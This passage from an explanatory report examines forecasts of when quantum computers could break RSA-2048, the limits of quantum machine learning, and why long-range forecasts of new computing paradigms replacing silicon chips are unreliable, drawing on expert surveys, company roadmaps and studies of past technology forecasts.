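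Slow decoding can also cancel out much of the benefit of using fewer qubits. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the decoding time for LDPC codes at 30 to 100 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds per step, an algorithm with a billion steps that each had to wait for the decoder would take almost a year, compared with under three hours at 10 microseconds. According to the paper, LDPC codes should eventually bring the requirement below 100,000 atoms, but the machine it designs uses several hundred thousand. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest figure. Such figures show how small a machine could be under favourable conditions, so a forecaster can't combine them with the growth rate of ordinary superconducting chips.

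### Extrapolating the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel built one of the few quantitative trend forecasts for quantum computing. They collected data on 52 systems from 2003 to 2020 and based the forecast on 39 papers about superconducting machines. They fitted separate exponential trends to the record numbers of physical qubits and the record error rates. They then used the surface code formula to combine the two into "generalised logical qubits", the number of nearly error-free qubits that a machine could support. This index can be a fraction, so it can also be calculated for machines too small to support even one such qubit.

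To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew the set of papers at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and fitted the trends again each time.

| Milestone | Generalised logical qubits | 90% range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | 1 | Early 2026 to early 2033 | Early 2030 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | Mid-2039 to mid-2058 | Early 2050 |

They considered the model optimistic. It combined the best qubit count with the best error rate, even though these usually came from different machines and designers seemed to face a trade-off between the two. It left out how well the qubits were connected, and it assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, which many experts doubted. There was also very little data. Fitting only the systems from 2014 onwards gave much earlier dates, which might have reflected faster progress or just noise.

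The forecast for the first milestone was right by the index's definition but too slow for what many people would call proof-of-concept error correction. The model gave less than a 5% chance of reaching the milestone before 2026, but Willow passed the error-correction threshold in 2024, and small groups of logical qubits have since run short algorithms. By the index, however, Willow is far from the milestone. The index requires a logical error rate of one in 10¹⁸, so a 105-qubit chip would need a physical error rate of about one in ten million to reach one generalised logical qubit.

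The RSA forecast has a more serious problem, because it extrapolated the hardware but kept the algorithm and the error-correcting code fixed. Its two median dates are 20 years apart, and the corresponding index levels differ by a factor of 4,100, or 12 doublings, so the index doubles about every 20 months. At an error rate of 0.1%, the model's target corresponds to 16 million physical qubits. Gidney's estimate of under a million is about four doublings lower, which would move the median from 2050 to roughly 2043. A requirement of 100,000 would move it to about 2038, if engineers could add the long-range connections without slowing their progress. By these rough conversions, five years of theoretical work changed the forecast by about as much as a large error in the hardware trend would have.

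### Surveying quantum specialists

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation for the financial sector, has published an annual expert survey on the date of a CRQC since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run it. In the first edition, 5 of 22 experts thought that a quantum computer would be likely or very likely to break RSA-2048 by 2030, and 11 thought so for 2035. The later editions report average probabilities:

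| Edition | Experts | CRQC within 10 years | CRQC within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | Up to 31% | – |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | – |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), and those for 2025 come from their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

A range such as 28–49% comes from the survey's answer format. Experts choose a band of probabilities instead of a single number, and the range runs from the average of the bottoms of their bands to the average of the tops. If four experts chose 0–5%, 5–30%, 30–70% and 30–70%, the range would be 16–44%. If all four chose 30–70%, the range would be 30–70%, which is wider even though they agreed completely. The range is therefore not a margin of error, and it doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

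The rise between 2024 and 2025 is probably more than noise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, two independent samples of these sizes would typically differ by about 7 points by chance, and the reported figures rose by 9 and 15. But the panel shrank by six people, and a change in who answers can move the average of a panel this small.

The survey's 2024 edition defines a CRQC as a machine that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. This excludes some of the smaller designs. The Pinnacle machine would take nearly a month, Gidney's machine up to a week and the 23,000-qubit cat machine just over three days. An intelligence agency with one important key to break might still be willing to wait. The latest edition is dated 9 March 2026, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), so it predates the estimates of May and October.

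Mosca and Piani have a commercial interest in the subject. Mosca is co-founder and chief executive of evolutionQ, and Piani is a senior research analyst there. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* describes the company as a leading provider of "quantum-safe" security. Forecasts of an early threat help the company find customers. The probabilities come from outside experts, which limits the problem, but Mosca and Piani choose whom to ask and how to present the answers. Their 2024 summary gives the optimistic 34% first and introduces the lower figure with "even".

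Their practical advice doesn't depend on a precise date. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so an organisation has a problem if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until a CRQC

If a bank must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to change its systems, a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) built within 17 years could expose some of those records while they still need to be secret. According to the latest survey, a CRQC is more likely than not to arrive within that time.

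The experts expect a CRQC much sooner than the trend model predicted. Sevilla and Riedel's model put the chance below 5% before 2039, whereas the latest panel puts it at 28% or more by about 2035. Experts can allow for better algorithms, which the model could not, and the improvements since 2019 support their view. They may also be influenced by their field's enthusiasm. The panel's five-year forecasts have so far put the probability of a CRQC low, so they can't yet show which explanation matters more.

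### Company roadmaps and NEC's exit

According to Quartz (2026), IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant quantum computer, in 2029, with 200 logical qubits running 100 million gates. Blue Jay is to follow by 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Starling would have a seventh of the logical qubits that Gidney's algorithm needs. Blue Jay would have enough qubits but run too few gates, because Gidney's algorithm uses more Toffoli gates than the 2019 version, which used 2.6 billion. IBM's schedule therefore doesn't include a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2033, at least with these algorithms.

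Other roadmaps depend on very fast growth. Techzine's *Riverlane aims to speed up quantum development by years* reports that the error-correction company Riverlane expects systems capable of a million reliable operations before the end of the decade and a trillion from 2033. If the million-operation systems appear at the end of 2029 and the trillion-operation systems during 2033, capacity must double about every two months. The Standard's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* reports that the Australian start-up Diraq has an eight-qubit machine in a Sydney data centre and plans to upgrade it to 150,000 qubits by 2029, which would take 14 doublings in about three years. Diraq builds qubits on silicon chips and hopes to benefit from existing chip factories, so a sudden jump is more plausible than it would be for hand-built hardware, but the company's past growth doesn't support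 the date.

NEC, the Japanese company that demonstrated the first superconducting qubit in 1999, stopped developing quantum computer hardware at the end of March, according to Jiji Press' *NEC Discontinues Quantum Computer Hardware Development* (September 2026). It apparently no longer expected enough profit, partly because no hardware approach had become dominant. *Practical quantum computers are over a decade away, says NEC* (Cooter, 2026) reports the company's own timeline. NEC will continue other work on quantum technology.

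NEC's decision is some evidence against the 2029 dates, since the company knew the technology well and gave up a position it had held for decades. But a machine could work in 2029 and still make no money until the late 2030s, so IBM and NEC could both be right. Each company also has an incentive to give the forecast it does. Roadmaps attract investors and customers, and a company that has just closed a programme would rather say that the technology is far away than that its rivals were ahead.

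Ars Technica (2026) reported in June that many people in the field expected useful quantum computers in five to ten years, and it called a new promise for 2028 "remarkably soon". In November, after a supercomputing conference in Chicago, Dan Olds wrote in The Register that quantum computers were at least five years from doing any work better than today's supercomputers. El Balad's *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة* gives his reasoning in Arabic. Basic scientific simulations need perhaps 100 to 500 logical qubits, and the surface code takes 500 to 2,000 physical qubits for each, so 300 logical qubits would take 150,000 to 600,000 physical ones. LDPC codes might reduce this to between 10 and 50 physical qubits per logical qubit, but these codes need different wiring, so existing machines can't adopt them through a software update.

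When quantum computers will become useful is also harder to forecast than when they will break codes, because classical computing keeps improving. Google claimed in 2019 that its quantum computer had done a calculation beyond any classical computer, but later work showed that a classical computer could do it. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) says this makes it hard to predict which useful problem a quantum computer will solve first. It proposes measuring machines by the number of qubits and operations in the largest circuits they can run reliably, which would at least give forecasters a consistent series to extrapolate.

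Few specialists now seem to doubt that large quantum computers are possible. Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that the voice in his head suggesting they might not be possible "can barely be heard".

### Getting data in and answers out

Diraq's founder, Andrew Dzurak, told the news agency AFP that quantum computers would be ready to ease the load on AI data centres within five years. He argues that many of the problems AI systems solve are better suited to quantum calculation. Sevilla and Riedel were more cautious in 2020, calling quantum improvements to machine learning "more speculative" than uses in chemistry and code-breaking. They expected quantum computers to be specialised devices that work alongside classical ones.

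Much of the early hope for quantum machine learning came from an algorithm for linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. A classical computer needs at least N steps to solve N equations, since it has to read them. The quantum algorithm stores N numbers in the amplitudes of about log₂N qubits, or about 30 qubits for a billion numbers, and its number of steps also grows with log N. Machine learning relies heavily on linear algebra, so researchers adapted the method to classification, clustering and other tasks.

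Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (2015) gave four conditions for this speed-up to be real. The computer must load the N input numbers into amplitudes quickly. It must also apply the matrix of coefficients efficiently, which usually means that most entries are zero or follow a simple pattern. The solution must not be too sensitive to small changes in the input, because the running time grows with that sensitivity. Finally, the user must want only a summary of the solution, such as an average, because each run ends in a measurement that reveals very little, and reading all N numbers would take at least N runs.

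Slow data loading is a severe limit on quantum machine learning. If a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds to load each number, loading a billion numbers takes almost three hours. A modern GPU can read them from its memory in about a millisecond. A special quantum memory could in principle load many numbers at once, but nobody has built a large one, and it would need hardware for every stored number.

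Training a language model meets neither the loading condition nor the read-out condition, because its input is trillions of tokens of text and its output is billions of weights, all of which the developer needs. Even an algorithm that solved equations instantly would have to read the text and write out the weights.

### A speed-up that disappeared

Even a quantum algorithm that meets these conditions may not beat every classical one. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It treats customers' preferences as a huge table in which a few types of taste explain most of the entries. The algorithm was exponentially faster than any classical method then known, and it avoided the read-out problem because a shop needs only a few good recommendations, not the whole table.

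Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm, but in 2018 she found one that did. The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that made it easy to load the table of preferences into amplitudes. Tang noticed that the same data structure lets a classical computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. A small sample of this kind is enough to produce good recommendations, so her algorithm's running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

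Tang's original algorithm was too slow for practical use, and the quantum version may still be faster by a large polynomial factor, but no longer by an exponential one. Tang and others soon ruled out similar claimed advantages for several other tasks with the same simple structure. The quantum algorithm for general linear equations has kept its exponential advantage, since a fast classical replacement would let classical computers simulate any quantum computer efficiently.

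### Flat training landscapes

Another approach, the parameterised quantum circuit, imitates neural networks more directly. It has adjustable settings in place of weights, and a classical computer changes them step by step to reduce the error. These circuits can run on small, noisy quantum machines, so they became popular well before error correction worked.

Training requires the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes when each setting changes slightly. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018) that in large random circuits the gradient is almost always close to zero and shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. The computer has to estimate the gradient by averaging random measurements, and the sampling error falls only as 1/√M for M measurements. If the variance of the gradient halves with each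 added qubit, detecting the gradient for a single setting takes about 2^n measurements for n qubits. That is about a million measurements for 20 qubits and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits. At 10 microseconds per measurement, the 50-qubit case would take about 350 years.

Researchers have found circuits that avoid barren plateaus, usually by restricting the circuits' structure. However, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) that the same restrictions often let a classical computer simulate the circuit, sometimes after a quantum device has collected some initial data. They did not prove this for every circuit, and well-chosen starting values might also help. A useful circuit must be trainable but hard to simulate classically, and few known designs meet both requirements.

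### Evidence for an advantage

Tests on ordinary data have been discouraging. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) compared 12 popular quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 datasets, and the classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement, the quantum links between qubits, often left the quantum models just as accurate, so quantum effects apparently contributed little. The tests were small enough for a classical computer to simulate the quantum models, so the results don't rule out a quantum advantage on larger problems.

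Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme proved in 2021 that a quantum computer can learn to classify certain data that classical computers can't, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography holds. But they constructed the data using the same kind of mathematical structure that Shor's algorithm exploits, and nobody expects photographs or text to have that structure.

The strongest experimental evidence concerns data that are quantum from the start. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022), Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 qubits of a Google processor to study quantum states. A machine that stored two copies of a state and measured them together could learn some properties from exponentially fewer experiments than one that measured each copy separately. The loading problem doesn't arise because the data never exist as classical numbers. The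 method could help physicists and chemists, but it has no obvious use for training on text.

In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), Huang and other colleagues designed quantum models that they could train without flat loss landscapes and whose outputs classical computers can't efficiently reproduce. They demonstrated the models on a 68-qubit processor. This counters the argument that trainable circuits are easy to simulate. But they trained the models on distributions chosen to suit quantum hardware, and did not show an advantage on a task that AI developers already care about.

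Some proposals would give only a quadratic speed-up, which reduces N steps to about √N. This applies to searching a list of possibilities, for example, and doesn't require the special structure that exponential speed-ups need. But each quantum step is very slow. If a GPU checks 10¹⁵ possibilities a second and a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per step, the two take equally long on a search of 10²⁰ possibilities, about 28 hours, and the GPU is faster on anything smaller. Against 10,000 GPUs, the quantum computer would need to run for about 30 years to catch up. Real searches need many operations per step, which makes the comparison worse for the quantum computer.

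Quantum computers could still affect AI indirectly. Their accurate simulations of molecules could provide training data for classical models that predict the properties of drugs or battery materials, and these models would need only a small summary of each calculation. This would increase demand for GPUs more than it would replace them.

A forecaster can at least estimate when quantum computers could break RSA-2048 by combining a hardware trend with a published estimate of the qubits and operations required. No comparable estimate exists for training a leading language model, because nobody has a quantum algorithm that would do it faster than classical computers. Until someone finds one, even a perfect forecast of the number of logical qubits in 2040 would not give a date for quantum computers to replace AI chips.

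## Why forecasts of a new computing paradigm are unreliable

Anyone who forecasts when a new computing paradigm will replace silicon has to predict how well an unfinished machine will work, what researchers will discover about using it, and how good ordinary chips will be by then. An error in any of these can move the date by decades. The record of old long-range forecasts is only slightly reassuring, since studies have found success rates between 14% and 76%, with the highest rate coming from the most lenient scoring.

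### No record to extend

The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out that all forecasting methods depend to some degree on historical data. A machine that doesn't work yet has no cost or speed to plot, and the first few measurements give a poor estimate of the rate of improvement.

A forecaster can assume that a new machine will get cheaper at the same rate as an earlier technology. A 100-fold drop in price would take 9 years at the rate Farmer and Lafond found for transistors and 46 years at their rate for solar modules. Even this range is probably too optimistic, because the data cover only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a price record. HP's memristor memory, for example, could not have been included because it never went on sale.

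Quantum computing is easier to forecast than most candidates because researchers have published qubit counts and error rates for over 20 years. But these figures describe parts of a future machine, and estimates of how many qubits it will need have kept changing.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument against predicting history in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries.

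Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but a forecaster can predict its date without knowing the content. Moore made his 1975 forecast without knowing most of the inventions that would make it come true. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as those economists use to test theories.

Moore's forecast was easier because it depended on many inventions. Suppose progress depends on 20 independent improvements, each with a 50% chance of success. Between 6 and 14 of them will succeed in about 96% of cases, so the total is fairly predictable. If it depends instead on a single discovery with the same odds, either all of the progress happens or none does. Popper's argument therefore matters more for neuromorphic computing, which lacks a training method as good as deep learning's, than for code-breaking quantum computers, whose builders already have an algorithm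 and a theory of error correction.

Surprises can also spoil forecasts based on plenty of data. Berkeley Lab describes a review of US energy forecasts going back to the 1960s, many of which overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000. The reviewers blamed forecasters for underestimating the importance of surprises.

### Competing with chips that keep improving

A new machine has to outperform the chips on sale when it is ready. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that this discouraged specialised hardware for decades. Developing a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. If general-purpose chips double in performance every two years, a design twice as fast as today's chips has no advantage by the time it reaches customers.

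Suppose that a new machine costs ten times as much per calculation as ordinary chips, and that its cost halves every year. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 halvings relative to the chips, so the two costs become equal after

years = 3.3 / (1 − 1/d)

where d is the number of years that ordinary chips take to halve in cost.

| Cost of ordinary chips halves every | Costs become equal after |
|---|---|
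| Never | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 years | 20 years |

The date when a new kind of computer becomes as cheap to use as ordinary chips depends on the difference between the rates at which their costs fall. When the rates are close, a small error in estimating either one changes the forecast date greatly. If the cost of ordinary chips halves every year and the new machine's cost falls no faster, the new machine never catches up.

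Progress in silicon chips may slow as they approach their physical limits, which would help every rival. But a forecaster who relies on this has to predict when the slowdown will come, and people have been getting that wrong since the 1970s. Some rivals also use silicon factories, so the same manufacturing advances could make both those rivals and silicon chips cheaper.

### Several conditions at once

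A new paradigm needs more than a working machine. Suppose a new kind of computer has to meet three conditions to take over much of machine learning by 2040. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| A large, reliable machine exists in time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Someone finds a useful learning algorithm for it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
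| It does the work more cheaply than classical chips | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three | About 4% | 15% |

The two forecasters differ by only 20 percentage points on each condition, but the optimist's final probability is about four times the sceptic's. Neither expects the new paradigm by 2040, although the optimist thinks each step is at least as likely as not.

Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make parts with enough precision. Engineers rediscovered the main ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to implement them. Hooker compares such cases to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike because each needs many things to go right.

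Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the next year. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Similarly, a large and reliable quantum computer would attract many more people to write algorithms for it.

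The calculation also covers only one kind of machine. If four candidates each had the sceptic's 4% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 14%, or 48% with the optimist's 15%. However, the candidates are not independent, because all of them could fail if silicon keeps getting cheaper.

### Few past cases

Without a trend, a forecaster might count how often computing has changed paradigm. Between about 1900 and 1965, calculating machines moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Four changes in 65 years would imply a 79% chance of at least one more in the next 25 years. But there has been no comparable change in the 60 years since. Based on those 60 years, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a 29% chance over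 the next 25 years. The choice between these estimates depends on where the count starts and whether integrated circuits, which are made of transistors, were a new paradigm.

People also remember past forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics cite a few embarrassing failures. Similarly, few people go back to check published lists of promising technologies. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted. Only four had sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had missed eight other technologies with large markets.

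### How long-range forecasts turned out

A fairer test is to grade every forecast in a set. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) did this for 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at technology forecasts made with many different methods. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of that team for Open Philanthropy, also covered population, energy and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked what five authors had written in the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

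| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight judges rated it, on average, as a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | 1 to 20 | The event happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | The event happened near the predicted date | 35% |
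| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | A working version existed anywhere in the world | 76%, with partial credit |

Kahn and Wiener did best on subjects such as business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and worst on human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. If they had given every item a 92.5% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.47, far worse than if they had answered 50% every time. But they never gave probabilities for individual items, and they denied that *The Year 2000* was an attempt to predict the future.

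Three of the studies found that forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Albright's judges rated about 80% of those on computers and communications as correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found accuracy of 87% for sensing, communications and similar technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

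Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. The economist John Kay similarly argued in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

These successes are impressive at a range of 20 to 30 years. But Kahn and Wiener could predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without predicting what they would be made of. Integrated circuits already existed in 1967, and silicon chips kept improving for the next 33 years. The successes are therefore evidence that people can predict how computers will be used decades ahead if the existing technology keeps improving, but they give little reason to trust a forecast that another technology will replace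 it.

### Why the success rates differ

Kott and Perconti's 76% is more than five times the 14% they report for Fye and colleagues' longest forecasts. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if it had passed its final tests and demonstrations, was on sale or was in use, "even if experimental". By that standard, a 1990s forecast of "quantum computers by 2020" would count as entirely true because companies were selling them by then, even though a forecast that they would do a large share of the world's computing by 2020 would have been completely wrong.

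Both Mullins and Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within a window around the predicted date. The window extended on each side by 30% of the forecast's length, which is 3 years for a 10-year forecast and 9 years for a 30-year one. If a 2026 forecast predicted optical computing for 2051, it would be correct if the technology arrived at any time from mid-2043 to mid-2058. Mullins found similar success rates at 10 years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%), but the longest forecasts had much wider windows. Fye and colleagues found a sharp drop in success after 10 years, but they excluded forecasts of more than 20 years, so their finding can't be applied to 30-year forecasts.

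How judges treat vague forecasts can change the result just as much. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Suppose 30 out of 100 forecasts are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are vague. The success rate is 30% if judges count the vague ones as wrong, 50% if they leave them out and 70% if they count them as right.

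Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements and removed qualifications from others, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that seemed specific enough to check. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither shows how accurate the full set of forecasts would have been, and removing the qualifications makes it impossible to measure calibration.

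Two of the studies evaluated forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Albright's judges accepted about 45% of its 100 innovations, and Mullins counted 12 successes (38%) among the 32 forecasts she checked from the book. The second sample is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of the studies shows how hard the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care over 30 years, in which the forecasts were right about whether 13 of them would happen. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 20. For most long-range forecasts, nobody knows how often guesses would be right. Mullins estimated this rate and found that every forecasting method beat it, but Muehlhauser does not find the comparison convincing. The studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this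 a "profound" limitation because such a technology could catch a military unprepared.

In Mullins's data, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and success rates in the three documents that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%, so the difference may reflect the documents more than the methods. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For a new paradigm, this suggests giving more weight to specialists' views on whether a machine is possible than to the dates they give.

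### Promoters and slow feedback

Quantum computing companies are not the only ones to benefit from predictions of early arrival, and the press can spread their optimism. John Rennie, who edited *Scientific American* when it published a set of technology predictions in 2005, later accepted that much coverage of new technology relies on publicity material and credulous reporting, and that he had easily come to share its optimism.

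Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early. If promotion distorted forecasts in general, most would be too early. But about two-thirds of the documents in Mullins's study came from governments and international bodies, which mostly had no product to sell. The results don't show whether companies' own roadmaps are biased, but they are a reason not to add ten years to every forecast regardless of who made it.

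Slow feedback affects even forecasters with nothing to sell. A researcher who makes a 25-year forecast at 30 finds out at 55 whether it was right, and then has time for perhaps one more. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known long-range studies had checked the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Research on skilled forecasters doesn't fill this gap. Most questions in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, covered events one to six months ahead. His earlier study of political experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year ones had come due. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, though by less than people often claim.

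Predicting intermediate milestones, such as the number of logical qubits in 2028, tests a forecaster's understanding of the hardware. But a forecaster could predict every milestone correctly and still misjudge whether the finished machine will have a useful algorithm or a competitive price.

### Deep learning as a test case

Deep learning's rise around 2012 should have been easier to predict than the replacement of silicon, because it was a smaller change. Researchers moved neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs, which the same factories also made from silicon.

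Hardware trends did give useful warning. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030. The two GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012 cost roughly $1,000 and had a combined peak of about 3 trillion operations a second, so hardware was ahead of his schedule. Researchers also knew what kind of hardware neural networks needed. Hooker cites essays from the 1980s arguing that the networks would require massive parallelism, and papers on running them on GPUs began to appear in 2004.

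But the hardware trend couldn't show what people would do with the extra speed. In 2010, the year for which Moravec had originally predicted human-level machines, computers still struggled to recognise everyday objects. Earlier test scores didn't predict the sudden improvement in image recognition in 2012 either. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses for a photograph. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Extending that trend gives about 23% for 2012, but AlexNet won with 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

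AlexNet also depended on events outside AI research. Video games had created a mass market for cheap parallel chips, and ImageNet had supplied more than a million labelled photographs. Even someone who understood neural networks perfectly in 1990 would have had to predict both developments to get the date right. A well-informed forecaster in 2010 could have given deep learning a good chance of success within a few years, because by then the chips, the data and some early results existed.

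### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the ideas behind deep learning were available by 1989, but most researchers took more than two decades to accept deep learning as promising. She attributes much of the delay to its poor fit with ordinary processors.

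In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later researchers did the same with a small number of GPUs. Ordinary processors at the time could do only a few of a network's multiplications at once, and they spent much of their time waiting for data because of limited memory bandwidth.

Engineers designed most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s and 1990s for programs that reasoned with logical rules, the dominant approach at the time. Some chips suited neural networks, including an analog one in 1991, but they had no mass market to pay for improved versions.

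Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to test how much hardware mattered, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with cheap GPUs. A lack of data and good training methods also held neural networks back, and small networks could already read handwritten cheques on the computers of the time. Her case is strongest for large networks, which researchers could not try on those computers.

She argues that specialised AI chips now make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a type of image model proposed in 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models. Because chip designers optimise for transformers, researchers could neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces text by gradually refining a noisy draft.

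Algorithms also influence which hardware gets developed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would create a market for it. This is easier when the new hardware is a modified GPU. Hooker notes that a chip is worth developing only if it will be used for more than about three years, so designers prefer to support methods that are already popular.

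The hardware lottery creates a circular problem for a new paradigm. Few researchers will develop learning algorithms for a neuromorphic machine that hardly anyone owns, and few customers will buy one without good algorithms. Photonic and analog chips can avoid this by running existing neural networks, but then they compete with GPUs on models that researchers chose partly because those models run well on GPUs.

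A comparison on today's models may therefore underestimate what a new machine could do with algorithms designed for it. Nobody can say by how much until the algorithms exist. The lottery also makes sudden change possible. As in 2012, people may buy a new kind of hardware in large numbers for an unrelated reason, and it may turn out to suit AI.

### What AI forecasts have in common with these

Forecasts of AI on silicon chips have several of the same weaknesses. Artificial general intelligence may depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and AI companies gain from predicting that it will arrive soon. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by some date also depends on both the capability and its widespread adoption.

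AI forecasters can measure working systems and get new results every few months, so their errors show up quickly, even if the final date remains uncertain. The AI Futures Project revised its dates within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, whereas someone with a 25-year forecast for neuromorphic computing might see no comparable evidence for a decade.

AI's main competitor also improves slowly. AI usually replaces human work, whose cost changes by a few percent a year. Suppose AI costs ten times as much as a person for some task and its cost halves every year. If wages stay flat, AI becomes cheaper after 3.3 years. If wages rise by 2% a year, this happens about five weeks sooner. In the earlier example, a new machine with the same starting gap and rate of improvement took 5 to 20 years to catch up with ordinary chips, depending on how fast the chips improved.

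Forecasting a new computing paradigm for machine learning also requires forecasting AI. A chip that takes ten years to develop has to suit the models people will run when it is finished. A designer starting in 2016 could not have known that transformers would dominate AI ten years later, because researchers at Google did not introduce them until 2017.
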